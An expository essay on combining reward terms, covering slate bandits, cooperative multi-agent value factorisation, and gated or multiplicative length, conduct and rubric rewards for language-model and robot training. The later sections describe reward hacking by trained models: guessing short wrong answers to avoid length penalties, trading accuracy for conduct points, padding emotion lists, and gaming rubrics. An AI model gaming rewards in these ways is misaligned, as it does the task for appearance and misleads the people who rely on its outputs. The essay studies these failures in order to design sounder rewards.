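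Rhuggenaath, Akcay and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for slate bandits with non-separable reward functions*, call a slate reward non-separable when the best slate can't be found by choosing the best option for each slot separately. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes interactions that change only the size of an option's effect and leave the best option for the slot the same.

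### A slate worth its best item

In their example, a slate has two slots and is worth whichever of its two items turns out better. The first slot can hold item a, whose reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5, or item b, between 0 and 0.1. The second can hold item c, between 0.4 and 0.5, or item d, between 0.15 and 0.7. Item c averages 0.45 and item d only 0.425. The average values of the four slates are:

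| | With c | With d | Effect of replacing c with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With b** | 0.450 | 0.425 | −0.025 |
| **With a** | 0.467 | 0.508 | +0.041 |

When the first item is b, the second is always better, so the slate is worth the second item's average. When the first item is a, the slate is always worth at least 0.4, so d's low results do little harm while its high results count in full. A learner that picks the item with the highest average for each slot chooses a and c, and misses the best slate, a and d.

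Raising an item's actual reward never lowers the slate's value, so the reversal appears only when we describe items by their average rewards. Training on the best of k attempts favours risky methods for the same reason.

Rhuggenaath and colleagues apply this to web publishers, who can offer the same advertising space in several auctions at once. The publisher sets a minimum price in each auction, and its revenue is the highest amount any one auction brings in.

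### Trying K slates instead of K^M

Their algorithm explores first and then commits to one slate:

1. Number the options in every slot from 1 to K. Show the slate made of all the first options N times, then the slate made of all the second options, and so on.
2. Record the reward of each slot every time.
3. For every possible slate, including those never shown, combine the recorded rewards of its items and average the results.
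4. Use the slate with the highest average from then on.

In the example, the learner only needs to show two slates, a with c and b with d. To estimate the reward for the slate of a and d, it takes one recorded reward for a and one for d, keeps the higher, and repeats this with the other records. With five slots and ten options for each, it needs to show 10 slates instead of 100,000.

If the best slate beats every other by at least Δ, the learner picks the wrong one with probability at most γ when

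N = (2/Δ²) × log(K^M/γ).

For a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, N is about 3,200, so exploration takes about 32,000 rounds. Showing each of the 100,000 slates N times would take over 300 million rounds. The learner still has to calculate an average for every slate in step 3, so the method saves trials more than computation.

The method assumes that the learner knows the formula that combines the slots and sees each slot's reward, not just the total. For the mountaineer, the learner would have to be told that the value is 3x − 4y + 9xy. It could then learn which choices lead to climbing and to danger, but it couldn't discover the coefficient 9.

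Finally, the slots' rewards must be independent. Suppose two films suit the same mood, so on any evening a viewer is equally likely to enjoy both or neither. A page with both films pleases the viewer half the time. If the learner has shown them only on different evenings and combines those records as if they were independent, it will estimate 75%.

Rhuggenaath and colleagues compared their method with two standard algorithms, each run separately for every slot. In simulations with five slots, one algorithm fell short of the best slate's reward by at least twice as much as their method did, and the other by at least 40% more. In a test built from real advertising bids, their method earned about 10% more on average.

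More recent work does not require seeing each slot's reward, but it restricts how the slots combine. Goyal and Sinha (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Logistic Contextual Slate Bandits with Bandit Feedback*, assume a single yes-or-no reward for the slate, whose probability is given by a logistic model. The model adds up the slots' scores and converts the total to a probability that rises with it. Their algorithms can therefore choose each slot independently, although they learn the scores for all slots together. One use is choosing worked examples for a language model's prompt. The restriction matters there because two nearly identical examples may help little more than one, but the model adds both scores in full.

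### Two agents and a penalty for failing to match

One learner fills every slot of a slate. When several agents act at once, each makes its own choice without knowing the others', even if they all receive the same reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this with two small games that researchers still use as tests. In the climbing game, both agents receive the payoff in the cell they jointly choose:

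| | Agent 1 plays a0 | Agent 1 plays a1 | Agent 1 plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is a0 with b0. If agent 1 switches from a1 to a0, the payoff rises by 41 when agent 2 plays b0 and falls by 37 when agent 2 plays b1.

Early in training, both agents choose almost at random. Against a random partner, a0 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, a1 averages −7.7 and a2 averages 3.7. For agent 2, b0, b1 and b2 average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore avoid a0 and b0, which together form the best joint action, and start playing a2 and b2, for a payoff of 5. Agent 2 then finds that b1 yields 6 against a2, and agent 1 finds that a1 yields 7 against b1.

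They stay there because either agent would get −30 by switching alone to its part of the best joint action. If agent 2 started mixing b0 with b1, it would have to play b0 more than 77% of the time before a0 became agent 1's best reply.

The penalty game has two equally good solutions, and its penalty k can vary:

| | Agent 1 plays a0 | Agent 1 plays a1 | Agent 1 plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays b0** | 10 | 0 | k |
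| **Agent 2 plays b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays b2** | k | 0 | 10 |

With a partner that acts at random, a0 and a2 each average (10 + k)/3, while a1 averages 2/3. The safe action, a1, therefore looks better whenever k is below −8, although the size of the penalty doesn't change what the agents could earn by coordinating.

Later results fit this calculation. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), several standard methods scored the maximum of 250 over 25 rounds when k was 0. With k at −25, −50, −75 or −100, they scored about 50, or 2 per round.

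Claus and Boutilier found little difference in performance between agents that learned the value of each joint action and agents that learned only the value of their own actions. An agent of the first kind has learned that a0 with b0 gives a reward of 11, but it still judges a0 by averaging over what its partner has done so far.

The agents did better with optimism, which means judging an action by its payoff if the partner responds in the best way. In the climbing game, this gives a0 a value of 11, a1 7 and a2 6. In the penalty game, plain optimism did badly because a0 and a2 both get 10 and the agents can't tell which one the other will choose. Weighting each optimistic value by the estimated chance of a match fixed this, and with k at −10 the agents reached one of the best solutions every time.

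Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built optimism into a modern training method by having each agent learn as if the others will take whatever actions are best given its own. The method found the best solution in the climbing and penalty games, but it requires comparing joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) also reports full returns at every penalty down to −100, and 11 per round in the climbing game. When rewards are random, an optimistic agent can mistake a lucky result for one that its partner could reliably produce.

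### A separate value for each agent

Eight agents with six actions each have 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, joint actions. Value factorisation avoids searching through them. During training, a central program learns the value of joint actions by combining one value function per agent. Afterwards, each agent takes the action with the highest value under its own function. This works only if the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action, a condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) call individual-global-max in *QTRAN*.

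Two early methods guarantee the condition by restricting how the agents' values combine. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) add them up. QMIX combines them with a neural network whose output never falls when any agent's value rises. This monotone mixture lets the size of an action's effect depend on what the other agents do, but each agent's ranking of its own actions must stay the same. This restriction is preferential independence, applied to agents instead of elements.

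Son and colleagues tested both methods on a game where two agents should both play A:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If all nine joint actions are equally common in training, A averages −5.3 for each agent, while B and C average −4. The best-fitting sum adds the averages of the two chosen actions and subtracts the overall average of −4.4. The estimated value is then −6.2 if both agents play A, −4.9 if only one does and −3.6 if neither does, so both agents avoid A.

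QMIX also learned to avoid A. Once A has the lowest value for both agents, a monotone mixture can't assign a higher value to both agents choosing A than to only one choosing it. Its best fit gives all five cells that involve A their average, (8 − 48)/5 = −8, and matches the four zeros exactly. The trained network came very close, with −8.08.

A monotone mixture could have done better here. Giving 8 to the joint action with two As and −6 to every other joint action leads to the right choice. Its total squared error is 288, compared with 320 for the fit that QMIX learned instead. But if each agent gets a fourth action with the same payoffs as B and C, the lowest possible error is 343 for a fit in which the agents avoid A and 518 for one in which they both choose it. Even perfect training would then lead the agents to avoid A.

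### Getting only the best joint action right

The agents don't need accurate values for joint actions they will never take. QTRAN therefore learns both an unrestricted estimate of each joint action's value and a sum of individual values. The sum must match the estimate at the best joint action and be at least as high everywhere else. In the game above, the sum was 8.00 when both agents play A and 6.13 when only agent 1 does. The second number is about 18 too high, but the agents still choose the best joint action because 8.00 is the highest sum.

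In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trace QMIX's failures to the equal weight it puts on every joint action. They keep the monotone mixture but change how much each error counts. In the four-action game, giving every joint action except the best a weight of 0.1 reduces the error of the fit that leads to the right choice from 518 to 52. The error of the fit that leads to the wrong choice falls only from 343 to 299. Rashid and colleagues prove that a suitable weight always exists if one knows the true values. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate which joint actions might be best.

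*QPLEX* (2020) writes a joint action's value as the value of the best joint action plus a term that is never positive. That term can depend on every agent's action, so it can be −20 when only one agent plays A and zero when both do. QPLEX reproduced Son and colleagues' table almost exactly.

Another option is to give pairs of agents their own terms, like the sums over small groups that decision theorists use. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) adds a learned payoff for each connected pair to the agents' individual values. Eight agents with six actions each form 28 pairs, so the pair payoffs take 28 × 36 = 1,008 numbers in each state instead of 1.7 million. However, the agents can no longer choose separately, so they have to exchange messages about which actions would suit their neighbours or let a central controller choose.

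Sums also fail when only one agent needs to act. Suppose two agents are each responsible for one of two broken pumps that back each other up. Each repair costs 1, and leaving both pumps broken costs 10, so the payoffs are −10 for no repairs, −1 for one and −2 for two. Repairing a pump adds 9 if the other stays broken and subtracts 1 if the other is repaired too. The best-fitting sum gives −7.5, −3.5 and 0.5, so both agents repair their pumps when one repair would be enough. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a repair game of this kind and finds that such redundancy exposes the limits of both sums and monotone mixtures.

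### Predators that stop hunting

Researchers test these methods on larger problems with a game in which predators have to catch prey together. In Son and colleagues' version, the team earns 1 if at least two predators catch a prey at the same time and loses P if one catches it alone. Suppose a predator's only partner joins in with probability q. Attacking is then worth q − P(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than P/(1 + P):

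| Penalty P | How often the partner must join in |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 33% of the time |
| 1.0 | More than 50% of the time |
| 1.5 | More than 60% of the time |

Predators that are still exploring often fail to join an attack, so each learns that attacking is bad and becomes even less likely to join in.

With a penalty of 0.5, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1.0 or 1.5, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At a penalty of 1.5, the basic version of QTRAN also failed to earn a positive reward, though a variant with a stricter condition on the other joint actions kept improving.

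In a test with eight predators and a punishment of 2 for attacking alone, Böhmer and colleagues found that QMIX never reached a positive return, while the method using pair payoffs solved the task. In the same setting, Rashid and colleagues found that both versions of weighted QMIX succeeded, and did so faster than QTRAN. QPLEX failed even though it can represent any values for the joint actions, which shows that training must also reach the right values.

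### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the climbing and penalty games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) tests coordination on both, and *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test whether a method can escape a local optimum. Recent work on value factorisation has focused on which solutions training reaches.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes QMIX's monotonicity restriction. Earlier analyses, which suggested that this wouldn't help, assumed that agents explore completely at random. Hu and colleagues instead let the agents mostly take the actions they currently value most, as they usually do in practice. They also change the learning target, because without monotonicity the agents' individual best actions may not give the highest joint value during training.

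The new, unrestricted version learned the correct payoffs in two 3 by 3 games. In the harder one, the agents earn 12 if both play A, 10 if either plays C and 0 otherwise. Ordinary QMIX estimated the payoff for two As at 0.1 and chose C for both agents. With a bonus for exploring new states, the unrestricted version also outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on difficult maps in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated football.

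Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that training moves away from any perfect fit in which the agents' individual choices don't form the best joint action. They argue that such a fit is a saddle point, from which the error falls in some direction. This can't be right as stated, because the error is a weighted sum of squares, which is zero at a perfect fit and can't fall further. The case for the method therefore rests on its experimental results.

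In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why the less restricted methods often settle on worse joint actions. They call a joint action stable if training keeps returning to it once the agents favour it. In weighted QMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not stable. In QPLEX, the best joint action is stable, but so are some worse ones, so the result depends on where training starts. In ResQ, a 2022 method that adds a correction to a monotone mixture, only the best joint action is stable, but so weakly that the agents can find it and lose it again.

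Their solution is to factorise the values in several rounds. They illustrate it with this game:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 5 |

In the first round, an ordinary monotone mixture leads both agents to choose C, for a payoff of 5. For the second round, the algorithm subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. The payoff is now 3 if both agents choose A and 0 otherwise. A is now at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other agent does, so a monotone mixture can represent the new table exactly and both agents choose A. In the third round, no payoff exceeds 8, so the algorithm stops and keeps A for both agents.

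The subtraction removes the penalties only while the agents search for a better choice than their current one. The separate estimate of joint values still includes the −12s, and the algorithm uses it to check that each round has improved the payoff.

Tao and colleagues tested the method with eight predators and punishments of 0, 2 and 5. Every method did well without a punishment. As the punishment grew, agents trained with the older methods increasingly avoided attacking, and their returns fell towards zero. Weighted QMIX worked only up to moderate punishments, and ResQ's results fluctuated. The new method did best at every punishment level. It was also among the best methods in six StarCraft II scenarios, while QMIX was among the best in three, so the new method didn't perform worse in tasks where a monotone mixture already works well.

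The method still depends on the agents trying the best joint action often enough to learn its value. In randomly generated games with three agents and five actions each, where only 5 of the 125 joint actions had positive payoffs, it always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions had positive payoffs. The method still did better than the others, but positive payoffs were too rare for it to find the best joint action reliably.

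## Penalties that apply in proportion to success

Predators that lose points for attacking alone can avoid the loss by not hunting. A language model with a length penalty can likewise reduce its penalty by giving a short wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem if it writes 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that make up its text. A correct answer earns 1, and the penalty is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens. The average reward for working on the problem is 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, while the reward for an immediate wrong guess is almost 0, so training teaches the model to guess.

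A gate fixes this by applying the length penalty only to correct answers. Working on the problem is then worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.084, and a wrong guess is worth 0. The gate changes the size of the penalty but not its sign, so it wouldn't be enough for the mountaineer, whose penalty on danger has to become a bonus during a climb.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With a reward for correctness alone, the agent stopped improving before it matched a smaller published one. Verma then added up five components:

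- correctness, scored from 0 to 1 by how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer (a measure called F1)
- a reward for answers that the retrieved text supports
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference 26.8% of the time on average. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the agent's outputs grew so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

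Verma blames the conduct points. Suppose good conduct is worth 0.4. A wrong answer with good conduct then scores 0.4, more than the 0.3 for a partly right answer with no conduct points. Verma argues that changing the weights only changes which conduct points the agent collects, and instead multiplies the conduct terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A.

A is the sum of the four conduct terms, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate, F1 × σ(F1), is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for one with an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct one. Good conduct now adds nothing to the reward for a wrong answer and 0.29 to the reward for a correct one. Because the gate's value rises gradually with F1, good conduct still adds something to the reward for an almost correct answer.

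Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from giving up accuracy to gain conduct points. In later tests, a run that simply added the reward terms did worse than the gated run but didn't collapse. A run with F1 alone collapsed after the agent started making needless searches. Verma concludes that the gate improves training but that the additional reward terms prevent collapse. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of about 30.8% and 23.1%.

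### Adding and multiplying within a group

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) work out how a length term affects training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

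Let R be the task reward and S a score that is higher for shorter answers, with group averages μ_R and μ_S. If the designer adds the two with weight λ, the advantage is

[(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / (standard deviation of R + λS).

The length term has the same weight λ for right and wrong answers. If the designer multiplies them instead, the reward is RS, which equals μ_S R + R(S − μ_S). Its average is μ_R μ_S + c, where c is the covariance of R and S. Subtracting this average gives the advantage

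[μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − c] / (standard deviation of RS).

The weight on length is now R itself, so it is zero for a wrong answer. Take a group of four answers, with S = 0.8 for short ones and 0.6 for long ones, and λ = 1:

| Answer | Advantage when added | Advantage when multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Right and short** | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| **Right and long** | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| **Wrong and short** | −0.78 | −0.98 |
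| **Wrong and long** | −1.18 | −0.98 |

The difference is larger if all four answers are wrong. With addition, the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. A smaller λ doesn't help, because it shrinks the reward differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. With multiplication, every reward is 0, so the group provides no training signal about length.

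Li and colleagues describe the product as a soft gate that weakens the length signal when the task reward is low, which is true within a group that mixes good and bad answers. If every answer has a task reward of 0.1, however, the 0.1 cancels just as λ did, and the short answers again get +1 and the long ones −1. With partial credit, a group of equally poor answers can therefore still train the model to write shorter answers.

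If R can only be 0 or 1, multiplying R by S = 1 + λP, where λP is the penalty, gives the same result as a gated sum, which adds λP to R only when R is 1. Both equal 1 + λP when R is 1 and 0 when R is 0.

### Shorter answers to mathematics problems

The method that Li and colleagues propose, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), multiplies the task reward by

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

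With α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. They compared GR³ with standard GRPO and two kinds of length penalty after 800 training steps. AIME24 consists of hard competition problems, and the MATH500 problems are mostly easier:

| Method | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
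| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

Fixed length limits reduce performance on hard problems, which need long answers. Arora and Zanette's method does well on these problems but badly on easier ones. It penalises only correct answers, so its penalty is gated on correctness and, by the proof above, could be written as a product. Its poor MATH500 scores therefore can't come from adding the penalty to the reward instead of multiplying the two.

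Li and colleagues blame the way the method measures length, in standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose the answers to an easy question average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 10. An answer of 520 tokens is two standard deviations above the average, so it gets 0.88 of the maximum penalty, while an answer of 500 tokens gets 0.5. Under GR³, S falls only from 0.752 at 500 tokens to 0.744 at 520.

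The evidence against ungated sums comes from other tests. Adding the length score without a gate lowered the task reward at every weight Li and colleagues tried. Another method, which also penalises long wrong answers, collapsed during training.

A multiplicative penalty still requires choosing its strength, α. In a longer run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising α from 0.33 to 1 cut the average MATH500 answer from 2,214 to 848 tokens but also lowered the AIME24 score from 45.2 to 34.9. Li and colleagues choose the largest α for which a fully correct answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage.

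They can't protect every correct answer in this way. Advantages average zero, so if all the answers in a group are correct but differ in length, some correct ones must get negative advantages, however small α is. GR³ leaves such groups out of training. *SmartThinker* (2026) derives a similar limit for a gated penalty. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, the longest correct answer keeps an advantage of at least zero only if

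λ ≤ p / (average length reward − lowest length reward).

Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong, the length rewards average −0.2, and the longest correct answer gets −0.7. Then λ can be at most 0.25/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5. As the share of wrong answers falls to zero, so does the limit on λ.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored 60.1 on AIME24 using 7,923 tokens, while standard GRPO scored 57.1 using 11,079. On one programming test, GR³ used about a third fewer tokens than GRPO but scored slightly lower, 41.6 against 42.4.

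Other work supports making length rewards conditional on success. *Think Right* (2025) gives its length reward only to correct answers. *GDPO* (2026) finds that a model trained on correctness and brevity often maximises whichever is easier, even when the two have equal weights. When the researchers gave the length reward only for correct answers, correctness dipped slightly early in training, then gradually recovered.

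### Multiplying by a negative reward

A product works as a gate only if the task reward can't be negative. Suppose a chat model's answer gets a task reward of −2, and α is 1. At the group's average length, S is 1/2 and the product is −1. At three times that length, S is 1/4 and the product is −0.5. The longer answer gets a higher reward because its smaller S shrinks the negative task reward. The multiplicative utility form allows this reversal when a term goes below zero.

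Li and colleagues avoid this in their chat experiments by subtracting a reference answer's raw score from each answer's and passing the difference through σ, which always gives a number between 0 and 1. A difference of −2 becomes 0.12. Multiplying by the length penalty then gives 0.06 at average length and 0.03 at three times that length, so extra length lowers the reward again. On one test of chat quality, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens for standard GRPO. Li and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only above a fixed reward threshold, but every threshold they tested did worse than standard GRPO and made the answers too short.

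The zero point of the task reward matters even when no reward is negative. Suppose a designer gives every answer 0.1 for correct formatting before multiplying by S. Wrong answers then earn 0.08 if they are short and 0.06 if they are long, so training still favors brevity when every answer in a group is wrong. Adding 0.1 to every reward doesn't affect ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the average, but adding it before the multiplication makes the length penalty partly apply to wrong answers.

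Verma's gate has a different sign problem. A fully correct answer scores 1 + 0.731A, which is below zero if the conduct terms sum to less than about −1.37. At A = −1.5, the scores are:

| F1 | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | −0.10 |

A wrong answer now scores higher than a correct one, and a half-right answer scores higher than both. Even before that point, once A falls below about −1.08, making a fully correct answer slightly worse raises its reward, because the gate reduces the penalties by more than the answer loses in correctness points. Keeping A at −1 or above prevents both problems. Without such a limit, an agent that finds the right answer after many repeated searches could score less than one that fails.

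Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, multiply by a length factor for another reason. Their model names the emotions in a video, and it learned to list many words because extra words raised the chance of a match. They tested three factors. If the correct list has four words and the model gives eight, the factors are:

- 1/(8 − 4 + 1) = 0.2
- 4/8 = 0.5
- log 4/log 8 = 0.67

All three factors stopped the overlong lists. Performance fell from 68.39 without a factor to 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 respectively. The strictest factor also made the reward deteriorate during training. Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. But when the correct list has only one word, the logarithmic factor gives no reward to a model that lists that word and one extra, because log 1 is 0.

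### Gates that are almost always shut

With a gate, a model that almost never succeeds almost never receives the conduct rewards. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show how much the initial success rate can matter. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only outputs that contained all of it. A model that started with a success rate of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

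With groups of eight answers, for example, about 25% of groups would contain at least one success at the higher rate, compared with 4% at the lower one. The models also differed in size, so the success rate may not be the whole explanation. Clay and colleagues argue that partial credit can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at first. A strict gate on a hard task removes that partial credit.

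Rare successes can also make training unstable. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 if half are correct. *TRiMS* (2026) finds that strict length limits create many groups with few successes, and that the successes' large advantages destabilise training. It therefore normalises advantages by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead of the group's.

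Verma recommends getting the model to succeed sometimes before gating anything, by training it on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. For long tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma also separates the terms that need a gate from those that don't:

- Penalties for unsafe actions, malformed commands and repeated loops always apply.
- Rewards for progress require a check that something really changed, such as a form field containing the right value.
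- Rewards for efficiency count only after success or verified progress.

The search agent's gate breaks the first of these rules because it also switches off the penalty for malformed commands when the answer is wrong. But penalties that always apply bring back the incentive to do nothing, so the reward for success has to be large and frequent enough to outweigh them.

### When breaking a limit discounts the penalties

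Robot training can produce the same sign error when a constraint scales down the whole reward. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot to walk over lunar terrain and move its arm to a given position and orientation. They use constraints as terminations, a method in which the robot's violations at each step determine a number δ between 0 and 1. The algorithm then multiplies the rewards for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ, so δ acts as the probability that the robot stops earning rewards, although the simulation continues.

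Hard limits, such as not falling over, have a δ of 1. For soft limits, such as a top speed of 0.25 metres per second, δ grows with the size of the violation, to a maximum of 0.25. If the robot exceeds the speed limit by half the largest excess so far, δ is 0.125 and it keeps 87.5% of its rewards from then on. If it breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ applies.

Most robot rewards include penalties, for example for using power, and δ scales these down too. Suppose the robot earns 1 for its task and pays a power penalty of 3. The last column of the table replaces the penalty with a reward for saving power, worth 0.14 at this level of use:

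| Violation | Share of reward kept | With a power penalty | With a reward for saving power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −2 | 1.14 |
| Soft limit, largest δ | 75% | −1.5 | 0.85 |
| Hard limit | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the robot earns the most reward by falling over. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore require every reward term to be zero or positive. Their reward for saving power is proportional to e^(−power/μ), where μ is a constant. This reward is highest when the robot uses no power, and it approaches 0 as power use rises. They rewrite the terms for smooth movement and stability in the same way.

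They argue that penalties are especially harmful here because power use rises with the joint forces and speeds that the constraints limit, so the penalty is discounted just when the robot is using too much power. The rewrite doesn't remove this discount. During the worst soft violation, saving power is still worth only 75% of its usual value, and during a hard violation it is worth nothing. The rewrite does guarantee that breaking a limit never raises the total. If the total is already positive, as with a task reward of 5 and a penalty of 3, breaking a limit lowers it even without the rewrite, from 2 to 1.5.

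Adding a constant to the reward could also keep it positive, if the penalties are bounded. With 3 added, the rewards in the penalty column become 1, 0.75 and 0. But the constant also determines how strongly the constraints deter the robot. With 10 added, the rewards become 8, 6 and 0, so the soft violation lowers the reward by 2 instead of 0.25.

The trained robot's arm came within 3.22 cm of its target position on average, and the robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 test runs. It exceeded the knee force limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a robot trained without the soft constraints. It still broke the speed limit 11.58% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away and each run lasted 10 seconds, so reaching them within the limit required walking at top speed throughout. These tests show that the constraints work, but they compare different sets of constraints, not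 penalties with positive rewards, so the case for the rewrite is based on the algebra.

### Scoring rubrics with negative items

For open-ended tasks, designers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model checks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard score as the sum of the weights of all the criteria that apply, including negative weights for faults, divided by the total of the positive weights. Any result below 0 is set to 0.

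Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for clarity and 2 for politeness, subtracts 4 for unsafe advice, then divides the total by 10 and raises any negative score to 0. A clear, polite answer with the wrong diagnosis scores 0.5, the same as a correct diagnosis that is neither clear nor polite. Unsafe advice lowers an otherwise perfect answer from 1 to 0.6, which is still higher than either of those. It lowers an answer whose only merit is politeness from 0.2 to 0, and an answer with no merits stays at 0. The floor at 0 makes the penalty smaller for answers that would otherwise score below 0.4, even if the designer didn't intend this.

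Designers can also turn a fault into a positive criterion, such as "avoids unsafe advice". With a weight of 4, this criterion would give a blank answer a score of 4/14 = 0.29. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a formula that can subtract such credit in advance, so that avoiding the fault adds nothing and committing it lowers the score by 0.4. It also tests for "vacuous credit", meaning credit that a judge still gives for a criterion after the evidence that should support it has been removed.

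In several recent methods, some faults cancel the credit a response would otherwise earn. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels the credit for the answer and for the positive criteria if the judge confirms a listed fault. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a series of checks for attempts to game it, each worth 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

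With a veto, the unsafe medical answer would score 0 instead of 0.6, but the judge's mistakes would also distort scores more. If a judge wrongly reports unsafe advice in 5% of perfect answers, the average score for perfect answers falls by 0.05 with a veto and by 0.02 with the weighted penalty.

Some reward functions are a compromise between a veto and a sum. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, breaking a strict rule gives the answer a penalty score on one dimension, while the other dimensions still count. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also considers groups of criteria that earn credit only if the answer meets all of them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of which criteria depend on others. With such a graph, a reward function could, for example, withhold credit for the right dose if the drug is wrong.

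### Comparisons between sums and products

Few studies change only the way the rewards combine. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that interpret images to decide when to reason, to reason well and to answer correctly. Multiplying these rewards beat adding them on all three tests for which it reports a comparison:

| Test | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| LogicVista | 60.7 | 63.8 |
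| MMMU | 63.8 | 66.1 |

*Trust Your Memory* (2026) trains an agent to control a smart home. Its reward multiplies the scores for each part, so failing any part makes the whole reward zero. When the researchers added the scores instead, overall accuracy fell by 4.62%.

Sums do well in other studies. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trains models to find the best explanation for a set of evidence. It adds a reward for correctness to two reasoning rewards, one for covering the evidence and one for getting the direction of explanation right. With one 4-billion-parameter model, the full sum reached 52.1% accuracy. Removing either reasoning reward lowered accuracy to 50.3% in one case and 50.2% in the other, both still better than correctness alone. *GrammarRL* (2026) finds that on each of three tasks, some weighted mixture of two rewards beats either reward alone. These results compare sums with smaller sets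 of rewards, so they don't show that a sum beats a gate.

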